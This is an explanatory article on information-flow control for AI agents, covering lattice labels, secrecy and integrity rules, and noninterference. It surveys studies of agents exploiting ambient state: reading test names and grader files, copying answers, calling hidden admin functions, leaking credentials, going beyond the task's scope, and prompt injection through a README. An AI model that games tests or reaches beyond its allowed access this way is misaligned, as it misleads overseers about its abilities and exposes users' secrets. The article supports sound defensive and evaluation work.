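# Information-flow control and what AI agents learn from their computing environment

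## What an agent can read around it, and what information-flow control is

Information-flow control is a set of computer security methods for restricting where data may go after a program has read it. A system attaches a label to data, carries the label along as programs copy and combine the data, and blocks any movement that breaks a stated rule. The basic theory dates from the 1970s. Since 2025, researchers have been adapting it to AI agents, which run commands on a computer and can therefore read data that nobody meant to show them, such as passwords left in the machine's settings, records of earlier work, and sometimes the answers to a test they are taking.

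### Agents and the machines they run on

A language model takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model in a loop that requests actions, such as shell commands, and reads their results. Each request is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and what to do with it. The harness, which is the software around the model, executes the tool calls and adds the results to the model's context, the text the model takes in when it produces its next output. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "scaffold" as another word for the harness, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from.)

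UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of course slides from 2026, describes one such step. The model outputs a request to run the project's tests. The harness checks the request against its policy and starts the test program, which the operating system runs with ordinary permissions. The output, "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s", is then added to the model's next input. In an example on another slide, the agent starts six separate programs in response to two short sentences from a user. No one picks out the part of a program's output that the task needs before it enters the context, so if a command prints a password, the model receives that too.

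The shell is the program that accepts typed commands and starts other programs. Every running program, or process, has a set of environment variables, which are named pieces of text such as a language setting or a database password. It normally receives them from the process that started it. A log is a file in which a program records what it has done. A mount makes a folder or disk from somewhere else appear as a folder in the file system available to a process. Operators often run agents inside a container, which gives a group of processes its own restricted view of the machine's files, processes and network. The container does not hide what the operator, or the script that built it, put inside.

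Ambient environment state is information that an agent can read where it runs but that nobody gave it for the task. A related term in the security literature, ambient authority, means the power to act that a program has merely because of where it runs. A password in an environment variable is an example of both. An old log file usually gives an agent no power to act, but the agent can still learn from it. Most ambient state is uninteresting, and some of it is necessary. For example, an agent that repairs a Python program has to find out which version of Python the machine has, and few people think to include that in the task. Whether information counts as ambient therefore depends on what somebody intended, which the operating system does not record.

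### Why a shell brings this access by default

On Unix-like systems, every process belongs to a user account, and the system decides whether the process may open a file by comparing the account with the file's permissions. A new process inherits the account of the process that started it and, unless somebody prevents it, that process's environment variables. *Your coding agent has your keys*, a programmer's blog essay, points out that the permission check therefore treats a command the agent launches exactly like one the user types. If a developer sets a token as an environment variable in a terminal, the agent started from that terminal inherits it, as do the test runner that the agent starts and anything the test runner starts.

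GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* describes what the company's own agents can access when they run on a developer's machine. Their tools for reading and editing files work only inside the project's repository and skip files that the version-control system is set to ignore, but shell commands can reach files anywhere. The agents also have access to every environment variable in the shell session except three named tokens.

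The shell undoes the limits on the file tools. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a tighter harness, sorts the effects of tools into reading, writing and executing. It treats executing as the broadest because one unrestricted command can read secrets, use the network or rewrite a project's version history. Shells are also standard in coding agents. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight coding agents in production use, and in all eight the harness passed approved command text to a system shell. Its threat model treats inherited environment variables as trusted and excludes reads of files outside the project, so the study doesn't cover agents that merely read too much.

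In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Under all three harnesses, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including API keys, which programs use as passwords with one another. They then had a real model try to read such a secret five times with each product. It printed the secret in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI, it masked the secret every time before printing it. Because the same model drove all three, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's behaviour, not to any protection in the harness. The tests show that nothing blocked access to the secret, but they do not show how often agents look for secrets on their own, since the model was instructed to look and there were only five runs per product.

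A smaller experiment in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) supports this. Goel placed secrets in the environment variables of an agent built on GPT-5.1, now an old model. Without protection, the agent behaved unsafely in all ten runs, where unsafe behavior included accessing secrets and taking other actions beyond the task. Goel designed the scenario to elicit this fault, so the result doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary work.

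In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended that access rest on explicit permission, so that "the default situation is lack of access". Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, argue that coding agents routinely invert this rule because they inherit the files, credentials and network access of whoever installs them. An operator can partly restore the rule by running the agent under a separate account or in a container with very little in it. Telling the agent to leave certain files alone is weaker, because it works only if the model complies.

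### Access control and flow control

Accounts, file permissions and containers are all means of access control. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of protective measures from the US standards institute NIST, describes access control as governing what active entities (users, and processes acting for them) may do with passive ones (files, devices, records). Typically, it determines whether a particular account may open a particular file. Under the usual kind, which NIST calls discretionary, a party that has received information is free to pass it on.

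Information-flow control governs where information may go after it has been accessed. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-4 Mappings* reproduces the NIST catalogue's separate entry for it. The entry covers the routes that information may take within a system or between systems, as distinct from who may see the information.

Suppose an agent has to find out why a customer's order failed. Its account has permission to read the order database and to open network connections, which it needs for downloading software packages. Access control checks these permissions separately, so no rule covers sending a row from the database over the network. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do its work. Under information-flow control, the row carries a label, anything a program computes from the row carries that label too, and the system checks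 the label before allowing data out over the network.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, calls access control a "gate" for this reason. It says that a sandbox, a restricted space in which operators run untrusted programs, likewise controls only whether the agent gets the information in the first place. The paper reviews eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure of information flow in every one. Outsiders carried out these attacks, but the paper says the same controls should hold when the cause is a model's own error or a misaligned objective.

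Access control and flow control overlap when an agent reads a file, because reading moves data from the file into the model's context. A flow rule can therefore bar certain data from the context, which limits what the agent reads much as a file permission would. The flow rule has the advantage of also covering copies. If a program with access to a protected file writes half of it into a log that anyone can open, the original file's permission does not apply to the log, but a flow-control label would stay with the copied text.

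The theory above is for ordinary programs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that language models paraphrase, combine and rewrite what they read, so labels can get lost. Treating everything a model derives as untrusted would be safer, but could prevent much of the agent's useful work.

### Reading, acting and leaking

Someone who wants to protect information from an agent may want to keep the agent from seeing it, keep the agent from acting on it, or keep the information from leaving the machine. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) divides the dangers similarly, counting an agent as unsafe if it can freely read sensitive data, combine signals in ways that violate a policy, or send results to outside services. People often confuse these aims, but a measure that serves one may do nothing for another. For instance, cutting the network connection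 keeps data on the machine, but the agent can still read the data and let it influence the work it submits.

To keep information from the agent, a system must keep it out of the context. *AOHP* (2026), an operating-system-level harness, does this for private data by replacing the text with a typed reference, a placeholder that indicates what kind of data it stands for. Trusted parts of the system handle the real value.

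An agent can still use information it has never read. A command can contain the name of an environment variable instead of its value, and the shell fills in the value when it runs the command. This lets an agent log in to a server with a password that never appears in its context, but also lets it send that password to a stranger. *AOHP* therefore also checks each sensitive operation for the source of the data, the purpose and the destination.

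Once the agent has read something, it is hard to verify that it is not acting on that knowledge. A harness can block a particular command, but it cannot easily remove a fact's influence on what the model writes next. A program that the agent wrote with the fact in mind may not mention it at all.

### An example container

Consider a coding agent that an operator is testing. The task is to repair a fault in a small booking service, and once the agent has finished, a grading program will run tests that the agent has not seen. The agent has a shell in a container with these contents:

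- the task files, in `/work`: the service's source code and a description of the fault
- an environment variable, `SCENARIO`, which names the hidden test scenario: `leap-day-booking`
- a second variable, `DEPLOY_TOKEN`, a password that lets its holder publish a new version of the service to customers
- a log of an earlier grading run, `/var/log/grading.log`
- a folder of reference answers, mounted at `/mnt/reference`

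Only the task files are meant for the agent, and any protection that stops the agent from using them has failed. The other four items are ambient environment state, and each could be there for an innocent reason. The launch script needed the scenario name to select the tests, the operator uses the same container for deployment, nobody deleted the log, and the grader needs the answers. The agent can find all four without breaking in, just by listing the environment variables and a few folders.

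The scenario name reveals what the grader will check. An agent that has read it can handle 29 February carefully and neglect everything else, and the score will then overstate how good the repair is. A name can also prompt an agent to look the task up or recall memorised material. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes a test set-up that replaces each task's identifier with a random alias so that an agent cannot use a puzzle game's public name in this way. If the test concerns the agent's conduct, a revealing name may also show the agent that it is being tested.

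The deployment token would not help the agent to pass, and it would let the agent do something the task does not call for, which is to publish a repair it judges ready before anybody has reviewed it. An outsider might also obtain the token. Goel describes how this can happen to a coding agent in a very similar container. An attacker writes instructions into a project's README file, and the agent follows them as though they were part of its job (prompt injection). The resulting commands inherit the credentials in the environment, and outgoing requests carry those credentials to the attacker. The attack does not require a software flaw. Hegelich and colleagues trace the pattern to Norm Hardy's "confused deputy" of 1988, a program that holds authority from two masters and cannot keep them apart. In Goel's example, the masters are the user and whoever wrote the README.

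The grading log may list the hidden tests with their expected results and show where an earlier attempt failed. An agent that reads it is no longer making an independent attempt, so an operator who averages scores over many attempts gets too high an average. Anthropic recommends starting each attempt from a clean environment because it saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some internal tests by examining the version history of earlier attempts. Of the four items, the log is probably the one an agent is most likely to open in good faith, because programmers read logs to find faults.

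An agent that can read the reference answers can skip the task. Anthropic advises test designers to prepare a reference solution for each task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders work, but these solutions should be kept out of the agent's reach. *ProtoArena* (2026), which tests whether agents can find weaknesses in network protocols, keeps hidden configurations and the verifier's files outside the agent's control to reduce the risk of spurious success. Instead of copying an answer, an agent could read it and write its own version, and a comparison of the two texts might not reveal that it had done so.

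Blocking the network would help keep the token from an outsider. It would not stop the scenario name, the log or the reference answers from causing harm inside the container, through files that the agent is supposed to edit. The scenario name and the log are dangerous mainly if their contents enter the agent's context, but the agent can misuse the reference answers without reading them, by copying them into `/work` with a single command.

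## Cases in which agents used information they were not meant to have

Most of the published evidence that agents use ambient state comes from tests, where researchers know what they gave the agent and can record every file it opens. Evidence from everyday work consists mostly of complaints, and users are more likely to complain about a deleted folder than about a file the agent had no reason to open. Tests therefore give a better estimate of how often agents do this, though only in artificial situations. In almost every case below, ordinary permissions already allowed the agent to read the information.

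### Names that identify a test

The `SCENARIO` variable in the example container has a close counterpart in *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) that tests whether agents can tell causes from coincidences. The agent designs a drone by choosing how well to protect each of seven components. It may send up to 200 drones on trial missions, in at most ten batches, and can inspect only the ones that return. It then submits a final design, and the simulator calculates how many of 1,000 drones built to it survive. In most of the 14 scenarios, a hidden cause makes the trial data misleading.

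During early runs, Chen and colleagues noticed that some agents seemed to have more information about the scenario than they should have. They traced this to the simulator's reply when an agent asks for its available design choices. The reply included the experiment's internal name, for instance `deployment_zone_trap_env_shift`.

The first words of that name identify a family of scenarios in which a hidden feature of the mission zone determines both how high the drones fly and how much electromagnetic interference they meet. The interference brings the drones down, but losses also correlate with altitude, so an agent can easily mistake altitude for the cause. An agent can infer from the word "trap" that an obvious pattern is false. One agent correctly concluded from the last part of the name that conditions would change between the trial missions and the final evaluation. It had collected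 no data that pointed to a change, and missions flown before the change could hardly have produced any.

Across the 13 affected models, agents repeated the hidden name in their final reports in 20% (Grok-4.20) to 62% (GLM-5.1) of trials, and stronger models generally did so more often. In those trials, survival was 9 to 28 percentage points higher than in a version of the test without the name, with a mean gain of 18.5 points.

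The name clearly helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. For GLM-5.1, survival rose from 66% to 94%. Chen and colleagues calculate that the best possible design should reach only 78% to 85%, depending on the family of scenarios, so better designs alone don't seem to explain the 94%. Repeating the name is also an imperfect measure of using it, because an agent can use a name without mentioning it, and stronger models may write fuller reports.

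The name came with an ordinary reply, so agents did not have to search for it. But in a version of the test that gave agents a shell, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, often explored the simulator's interface and called administrative functions that returned the true settings of the experiment. In some sessions it also tried to reset the game after a failed final submission. Chen and colleagues had not intended agents to see the settings, but nothing blocked access to them. The exploration used so many steps that many of these runs never produced a valid final design.

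Chen and colleagues call all of this hacking and conclude that an agent looks for shortcuts when it has the chance. This explanation fits the use of administrative functions, but it fits less well when an agent reads a reply it asked for and draws the obvious inference, as a human player probably would. The researchers have since removed the agent's access to both the name and the administrative functions, which limits what it can read whatever its motives.

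ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract games whose rules the player has to discover. Its public games are named with short codes such as `dc22`, which can be useful to an agent even if they mean nothing by themselves. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes early versions of a harness that ran a coding agent in a container, kept the game software behind a separate server and left the game's name out of the prompt. Later audits found that the agent could still recover the name from the server or from the list of running processes. Some files and environment variables also contained the word "ARC", and the container had internet access.

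The agent had broad access to the system, so ordinary permissions allowed it to read the game's name. It could then search the web for published score records or solutions. Rodionov audited old runs and found one clear case, in which GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a score record or related material during a run on `dc22`. In an older run, GPT-5.4 appears to have started a second copy of the game, which would have let it try out moves without affecting its score. In several other runs, agents searched the web but apparently learned nothing useful. Rodionov gives no rates, but observed that simpler agents with fewer constraints on their behaviour were more likely to use unintended channels.

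Hiding a game's name does not rule out the possibility that a model recalls the game from training. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov points out that GPT-5.5 and a later model were released after the public games, and that a model might still recognise a game by playing it.

Rodionov's later harness closed the channels that the audits had found, but *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, a follow-up from October 2026, reports that one route to web search stayed open despite restrictions on the agent's network connections. The study excluded every block of runs in which an agent had tried to use that route.

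### Answers left within reach

An agent that finds a file of answers can use it instead of doing the work, whereas a name only gives it a hint. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often agents take this and other shortcuts. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. Thaman tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025, all now superseded, on work such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each agent had a shell and no network connection.

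The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These figures cover six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the scoring program and inventing intermediate results. Agents used leaked answers or other information available alongside the task in only 24% of exploits. Since the average exploit rate was about 6.5%, agents probably used such information in roughly 1% to 2% of runs.

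In one of these cases, the task was to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found an index belonging to the grading program, and copied the identifiers from it in two tool calls. The answer was correct, so a grader that checked only the output would not have detected the copying. When Thaman removed the folder from the agent's environment, o3 solved the task honestly.

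The index was in the agent's own workspace, where any command could read it. Thaman says the set-up follows common practice and has no deliberately added weaknesses. The test files in SWE-bench, a well-known coding benchmark, are also in a workspace the agent can read.

The agent's instructions said where to find the task and where to put the results, but did not mention other files or tell the agent to leave the index alone. Where models showed their reasoning, they explicitly justified 72% of their exploits. A typical justification for opening the grader's files was that they probably contained precomputed summaries and that checking them first would save time. A new employee might reason the same way about an unlabelled folder. It is therefore hard to tell whether an agent set out to cheat just from the fact that it read the files.

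Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks with the same shortcuts available, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It reached 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, again counting all six kinds of exploit. A low exploit rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave on hard ones.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted files so that software could count every read. They gave 12 models text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word, and simple commands for listing, reading and writing files. In the single-player games, one of the files contained the solution. In the two-player games, a file contained the instructions given to both players, which reveal information that an agent should have to infer from its opponent's play.

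Each model played five sequences of three games in each environment, and remembered the earlier games in a sequence. On average, models read the solution in 12.7% of sequences and the opponent's instructions in 17.5%. The averages conceal large differences:

| Model | Read the planted solution | Read the opponent's instructions |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-Codex | 23.6% | 26.5% |
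| o3 | 29.1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 34.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12% | 28.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.8% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from a few dozen sequences, so small differences are weak evidence. The large differences show that how a model behaves with one kind of file is a poor predictor of how it behaves with another. For example, an operator who had tested o3 only with the opponent's instructions would have thought it entirely reliable.

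The file commands that Roth and colleagues supplied allowed all of these reads. Any read of the solution counted as a hack, even if the agent was only curious about the file's contents. The games can be played without opening any files, so the rates may not apply to programming, where an agent has to open many files.

In further experiments with five of the models, Roth and colleagues found that exploits usually became more common as the games became harder, in line with Thaman's result. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but did not eliminate them. Both findings cover exploits of planted software faults as well as reads of the solution. The researchers also had three models play ten games of Wordle in a row. The models often played several games before they found the solution file, but a model that had used it once almost always did so again. A short test can therefore miss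 this behaviour, because it may end before the agent finds the file.

### Credentials

The broadest evidence from ordinary use is in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Most (205) come from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

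The paper classifies 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses that had not been shown to cause harm. Of the incidents and attacks, 17% (about 35) were leaks of secrets, 44% were unwanted writes and 39% were unwanted deletions. The leaked secrets included API keys, credentials for logging in to other computers, and `.env` files, which store values for environment variables.

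These percentages are shares of reported harm. They do not measure how likely an agent is to leak a password, since nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble. They probably also understate leaks relative to deletions, because a leak that neither the user nor a researcher notices is never reported. Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the affected user had noticed the harm, 8% never had, and those cases typically involved silent credential theft that security researchers uncovered.

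The agents in the study ran with their users' privileges, so ordinary permissions generally allowed them to read the files. In 77 of the 290 reports, the agent could use the shell to bypass a rule that the harness applied to its built-in file tools. These cases differ from Thaman's because someone had explicitly forbidden access to the file.

Zhong and colleagues found far more reports in which the model took an action that did not match what the user wanted (130) than reports of prompt injection by outsiders (21). But these counts cover every kind of misuse, and attackers may well account for a larger share of the leaks.

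An agent can also leak information while trying to meet a reasonable need. *'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026), a news report from November 2026, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant collected all the variables on the computer and leaked working passwords. According to the report, it had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and the leaked material included passwords for live systems and tokens from human resources. Ordinary permissions would have let it read any environment variables it had inherited, though it was presumably looking for only a few settings. We can't tell from a single case how often this happens, but it resembles o3's use of the grader's index in that the agent ran into a problem and took whatever information it could access.

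### Private files

There is less evidence about private files that contain no passwords. Zhong and colleagues found that 42% of the incidents and attacks caused harm outside the project the agent was working on. Users' own files were affected in 14% of cases, system files in 15% and secrets in 13%. The figure for users' files includes destroyed documents, so it does not measure how often agents read files they should not.

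In one report that does concern reading, a user asked an agent to find a file in the project, and it searched the user's entire home directory. Ordinary permissions allowed the search. Zhong and colleagues class this as one of 50 reports of wrong scope, in which the model understood the task but went beyond its limits. Such a search may bring the names of medical or financial documents into the agent's context without causing damage the user would notice, so similar cases probably go unreported.

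Some reads outside the project are legitimate. Programs look up the user's settings in the home directory, and some users work in several folders at once. Zhong and colleagues also found 41 reports in which a sandbox did not suit the work. Some of these sandboxes blocked test suites or builds, and others left sensitive material accessible inside.

A program the agent starts can also read a private file without any of the file's contents entering the agent's context. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a project that depends on a malicious software package. When the agent builds the project, the package's script reads the key the user needs to log in to other machines. The user has approved what looks like an ordinary build command, and the agent receives only the command's output, so the session transcript would contain no record of the key being read.

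## Labels, their ordering and the rules for permitted flows

Ordinary file permissions allowed nearly all the reads described above, but flow rules could have blocked many of them. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) worked out what form flow rules must take to be consistent with one another, and systems for agents still use the result.

### The lattice model

In Denning's model, every place that can hold information, such as a file or a variable, has a label. The relation A → B means that information labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. The operation ⊕ combines two labels. If a program computes a value from inputs labelled A and B, the value gets the label A ⊕ B, whether the program added the inputs, compared them or picked the longer one. The program may store the value in a place labelled C only if A ⊕ B → C.

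Denning derives the properties of the relation from what a program could do with each permission. Information may always stay where it is, so A → A. If it may move from A to B and from B to C, forbidding a direct move from A to C would achieve nothing, because a program could move it through B. If information may flow both ways between two labels, one of them is redundant. A relation with these properties is a partial order, in which some pairs of labels may allow no flow in either direction.

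The combined label must be the least upper bound of the two labels, also called their join. It must be an upper bound because otherwise a program that may store *a* + *b* somewhere, but not *a*, could set *b* to zero and store the sum. It must be the least one because a program that may copy *a* and *b* separately to the same place could combine them there. Denning also assumes that there are finitely many labels and that one of them is lowest. It follows that any two labels also have a greatest lower bound, so the labels form a lattice. A program may send data to several places at once only if the data may flow to the greatest lower bound of their labels.

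The simplest lattice is a single ranking of levels, such as unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Labels can also be sets of categories, which are more flexible. Denning's example is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, which gives eight labels, from the empty set to all three categories. A → B holds if every category in A is also in B, and the join of two labels is their union. A summary of a person's medical and financial records can therefore go only to places whose labels include both categories.

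### The example container with labels

The example container needs only two categories, "eval" for information about the test and "cred" for credentials. They give four labels: {}, {eval}, {cred} and {eval, cred}. The task files get {}. `SCENARIO`, the grading log and the reference answers get {eval}, and `DEPLOY_TOKEN` gets {cred}.

The container has three sinks, places where the harness checks labels before data leaves or takes effect:

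- The submission goes to the grading program and accepts any label without "eval", which means {} or {cred}. The operator already has the token, so sending it to the grader reveals nothing new.
- The network accepts only {}.
- The deployment tool accepts {cred}, because it needs the token, and therefore also {}.

The context label starts at {}. Each time the agent reads something, the new context label is the join of the old one and the label of what it read. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an agent system that updates its context label after reads in the same way, and anything the agent then derives from its context inherits that label. If the harness checks the context label before every use of a sink, the agent's reads have these effects:

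| What the agent has read | Context label | Submission | Network | Deployment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task files | {} | open | open | open |
| Task files, `DEPLOY_TOKEN` | {cred} | open | closed | open |
| Task files, `SCENARIO` | {eval} | closed | closed | closed |
| Task files, `DEPLOY_TOKEN`, grading log | {eval, cred} | closed | closed | closed |
| Task files, list of all environment variables | {eval, cred} | closed | closed | closed |

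The order of the reads makes no difference, and rereading the task files does not lower the label. In the last row, a single command that programmers run routinely, listing the environment variables, closes all three sinks, including the one for the submission the agent was started to produce.

The system has to label files as well as the agent's context. If the agent copies the reference answers into `/work` without reading them, its context label stays at {}, so the copies must be labelled {eval} to keep them out of the submission.

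The deployment tool's rule is also too coarse. If the tool accepts {cred}, it would accept code with the token pasted into it and publish that code to customers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) avoids this kind of problem by labelling each argument of a tool call separately. The deployment tool could then accept {cred} for the password and only {} for the code.

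### Secrecy and trust

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula published the best-known secrecy rules in 1973, for military computers. Under the first rule, "no read up", a program may read a file only if the file's label is at or below the program's own. Under the second, "no write down", a program may write to a file only if the file's label is at or above the program's. Without the second rule, a faulty or tampered-with program with top-secret clearance could copy a top-secret file into an unclassified one.

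Kenneth Biba's rules, from the same decade, protect integrity by keeping unreliable data from corrupting reliable data. They reverse both of Bell and LaPadula's rules. A trusted program may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted program may not write to more trusted files. In another version, a trusted program may read less trusted data, but its level then drops to that of the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this version to agents. A model that reads untrusted text drops to a lower level, and the rule against writing upwards then stops it from authorising an action that requires high integrity.

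The two sets of rules run in opposite directions because secrecy rules keep secrets from reaching less secret places, while integrity rules keep bad data from reaching more trusted ones. Ray (2018) points out in lecture slides that if one label has to serve both purposes, information can never leave its own level. Secrecy allows a flow from A to B only if A is at or below B, and integrity allows it only if A is at or above B.

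The usual solution is to give data two independent labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity. Costa and colleagues put trusted below untrusted, so that permitted flows go upwards for both. The lowest combined label is then "trusted and public", the highest is "untrusted and secret", and the join applies to each part. They also describe labels that list people. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document, and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text based on both. If the lists instead show who may have written each document, all four may have influenced the text.

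In the example container, a README file from an outsider would be public but untrusted. An agent that had read it could still submit its work, but the harness would block it from using the deployment tool if that tool required a trusted context. As Costa and colleagues note, a secrecy check alone does not prevent prompt injection, but it does limit the damage, because an injected instruction cannot cause a forbidden flow.

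Integrity labels don't stop an agent from using ambient state such as the grading log and the reference answers. Both are accurate and come from the operator, so an integrity rule would let the agent read them and act on them. Preventing this requires secrecy labels, even though the operator may not think of a log file as secret.

### Refusing the read or raising the label

An operator can apply secrecy labels to an agent's reads in two ways. The first gives the agent a fixed clearance, the highest label it may receive, and refuses any read above it. The second, used in the table above, allows every read and raises the context label.

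As Denning describes for ordinary programs, a process with a fixed clearance P may read from A only if A → P and write to B only if P → B. Any flow from A to B through the process therefore satisfies A → B, so the system doesn't have to track what happens inside the process. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) adopts these rules for agents. It also says they keep untrusted input out of high-assurance data, which is true only if the order is reversed for trust.

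With a clearance of {}, the agent in the example can read only the task files and can use all three sinks. A clearance of {cred} lets it read the token but blocks the network from the start, even if it never reads the token. A clearance of {eval, cred} lets it read everything but use no sinks. With a rising label instead of a fixed clearance, the agent loses a sink only when it reads data that may not flow there.

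A fixed clearance limits what the agent learns, while a rising label limits only what it does afterwards. Denning considers a system in which every label can rise, including those of users, and rejects it as impractical because an unclassified user could raise his own clearance just by opening a top-secret file. An agent under a rising label can likewise learn the name of the hidden scenario whenever it likes, but it then loses the use of its sinks.

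Whether that is enough depends on what the operator wants to protect. If the only concern is an inflated score, closing the submission is sufficient, since the contaminated work never reaches the grader. If the operator is testing the agent's conduct, they will judge the transcript, and an agent that has recognised the test may behave differently from that point on. The system can't stop this flow at a sink, because there is none between the name and the behaviour. The context label can still show the operator the step from which the transcript is unreliable, but the system has to refuse the read to prevent the problem.

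Text in a model's context stays in the input for each later output, even if the model is told to ignore it. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents, never drops a label just because the model seems not to have used part of its context. Without declassification (a deliberate decision to release the data), the harness can return to a lower label only by starting a new context that omits the data and everything derived from it. In earlier systems with this kind of label, a program could likewise read something that prevented it from continuing its work, and somebody then had to restart it.

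The two methods can also be combined, so that the context label rises but may not exceed a clearance. If the agent in the example has a clearance of {cred}, it starts with network access, loses it on reading the token, and can never read anything labelled {eval}. This seems the better choice for that container, because the agent does not need any "eval" material for its task and refusing those reads does little harm. But a refusal can stop an agent from doing its job, for instance if someone has put "eval" on a log that it needs to find the fault.

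### Explicit and implicit flows

So far, data has moved by being read, copied or sent. It can also influence which action a program takes, as in these three lines, where `hint` starts at 0:

```
copy = scenario
if scenario == "leap-day-booking":
    hint = 1
```

The first line creates an explicit flow, because it copies the data itself. The other two lines create an implicit flow from `scenario` to `hint`. No part of the scenario's name ends up in `hint`, but anyone who sees the value of `hint` knows whether the scenario is the leap-day one. Denning points out that this is true even when the program skips the assignment, because a `hint` of 0 means the scenario is not the leap-day one.

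Skipped steps are a problem for taint tracking, which carries labels along while a program runs. Denning gives an example by J. S. Fenton, in which `a` is secret and the tracker changes a variable's label only when the program assigns to it:

```
b = c = False
if not a: c = True
if not c: b = True
```

If `a` is true, the program skips the assignment in the second line. `c` stays false and keeps the lowest label, so the third line sets `b` to true, also with the lowest label. If `a` is false, the second line sets `c` to true and gives it the label of `a`. The program then skips the assignment in the third line, and `b` stays false with the lowest label. In both cases `b` ends up equal to the secret `a`, while the tracker treats `b` as public.

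Denning's remedy is for a compiler to find the branches that the program might have taken and update the labels for those too. An agent has no equivalent, because the choice happens inside the model and nobody can list the other actions it might have taken.

A context label closes part of this gap. If everything the agent writes gets the context label, then an action it takes because of a secret carries that secret's label, but an action it refrains from leaves nothing to label. Denning shows that Fenton's trick also works when it is split between two processes, and the same would apply to two agents. Suppose the first agent reads the grading log and creates an empty file only if the log mentions leap days. If it creates no file, no label changes, and the second agent can learn from the file's absence that the log doesn't mention them.

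The checks can also leak information. Denning notes that a program could break the rules on purpose, so that someone with access to the record of refused operations could read a secret from it. Checking a program before it runs avoids this. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies this approach to agents. The agent writes its next step as a program, and a type checker rejects it before execution if it breaks a policy expressed in the types. A label that rises during a run can also leak information. If an agent has been using the network and its requests suddenly stop, an outsider can guess that it has read something secret.

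### Noninterference and explicit secrecy

A precise definition is needed to say whether a system allows implicit flows. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the standard strict one, noninterference. They model a computer as a machine that receives a sequence *w* of commands, each from a particular user. Let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the sequence, and let *w* − *G* be the same sequence with every command from the group *G* deleted. Group *G* does not interfere with group *H* if

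out(*w*, *u*) = out(*w* − *G*, *u*)

for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*. In other words, the members of *H* would see exactly the same if *G* had done nothing. For secrecy levels, the requirement is that users at any given level do not interfere with users at lower levels.

This definition of noninterference compares sequences of commands that start from the same initial state, so it does not protect information, including ambient state, that was already in the machine. If `SCENARIO` is part of the initial state, an agent can read it without violating the definition. Covering the variable would require treating the launch script's steps as commands from a user with higher clearance.

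A later version compares starting states instead. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, state it for programs whose secret inputs are in memory at the start. Two starting memories *s*₁ and *s*₂ are low-equivalent, written *s*₁ =ₗ *s*₂, if they agree on everything the observer has clearance for. A program satisfies noninterference if

*s*₁ =ₗ *s*₂ implies output(*s*₁) = output(*s*₂)

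for all runs that finish. What this means for an agent depends on who the observer is. If the observer is the grader, two containers that differ only in their grading logs must lead to the same submission. The agent may read the log, provided that this changes nothing in what it submits. If the agent itself is the observer, with a clearance of {}, the two containers must look the same to the agent, which limits what it can learn.

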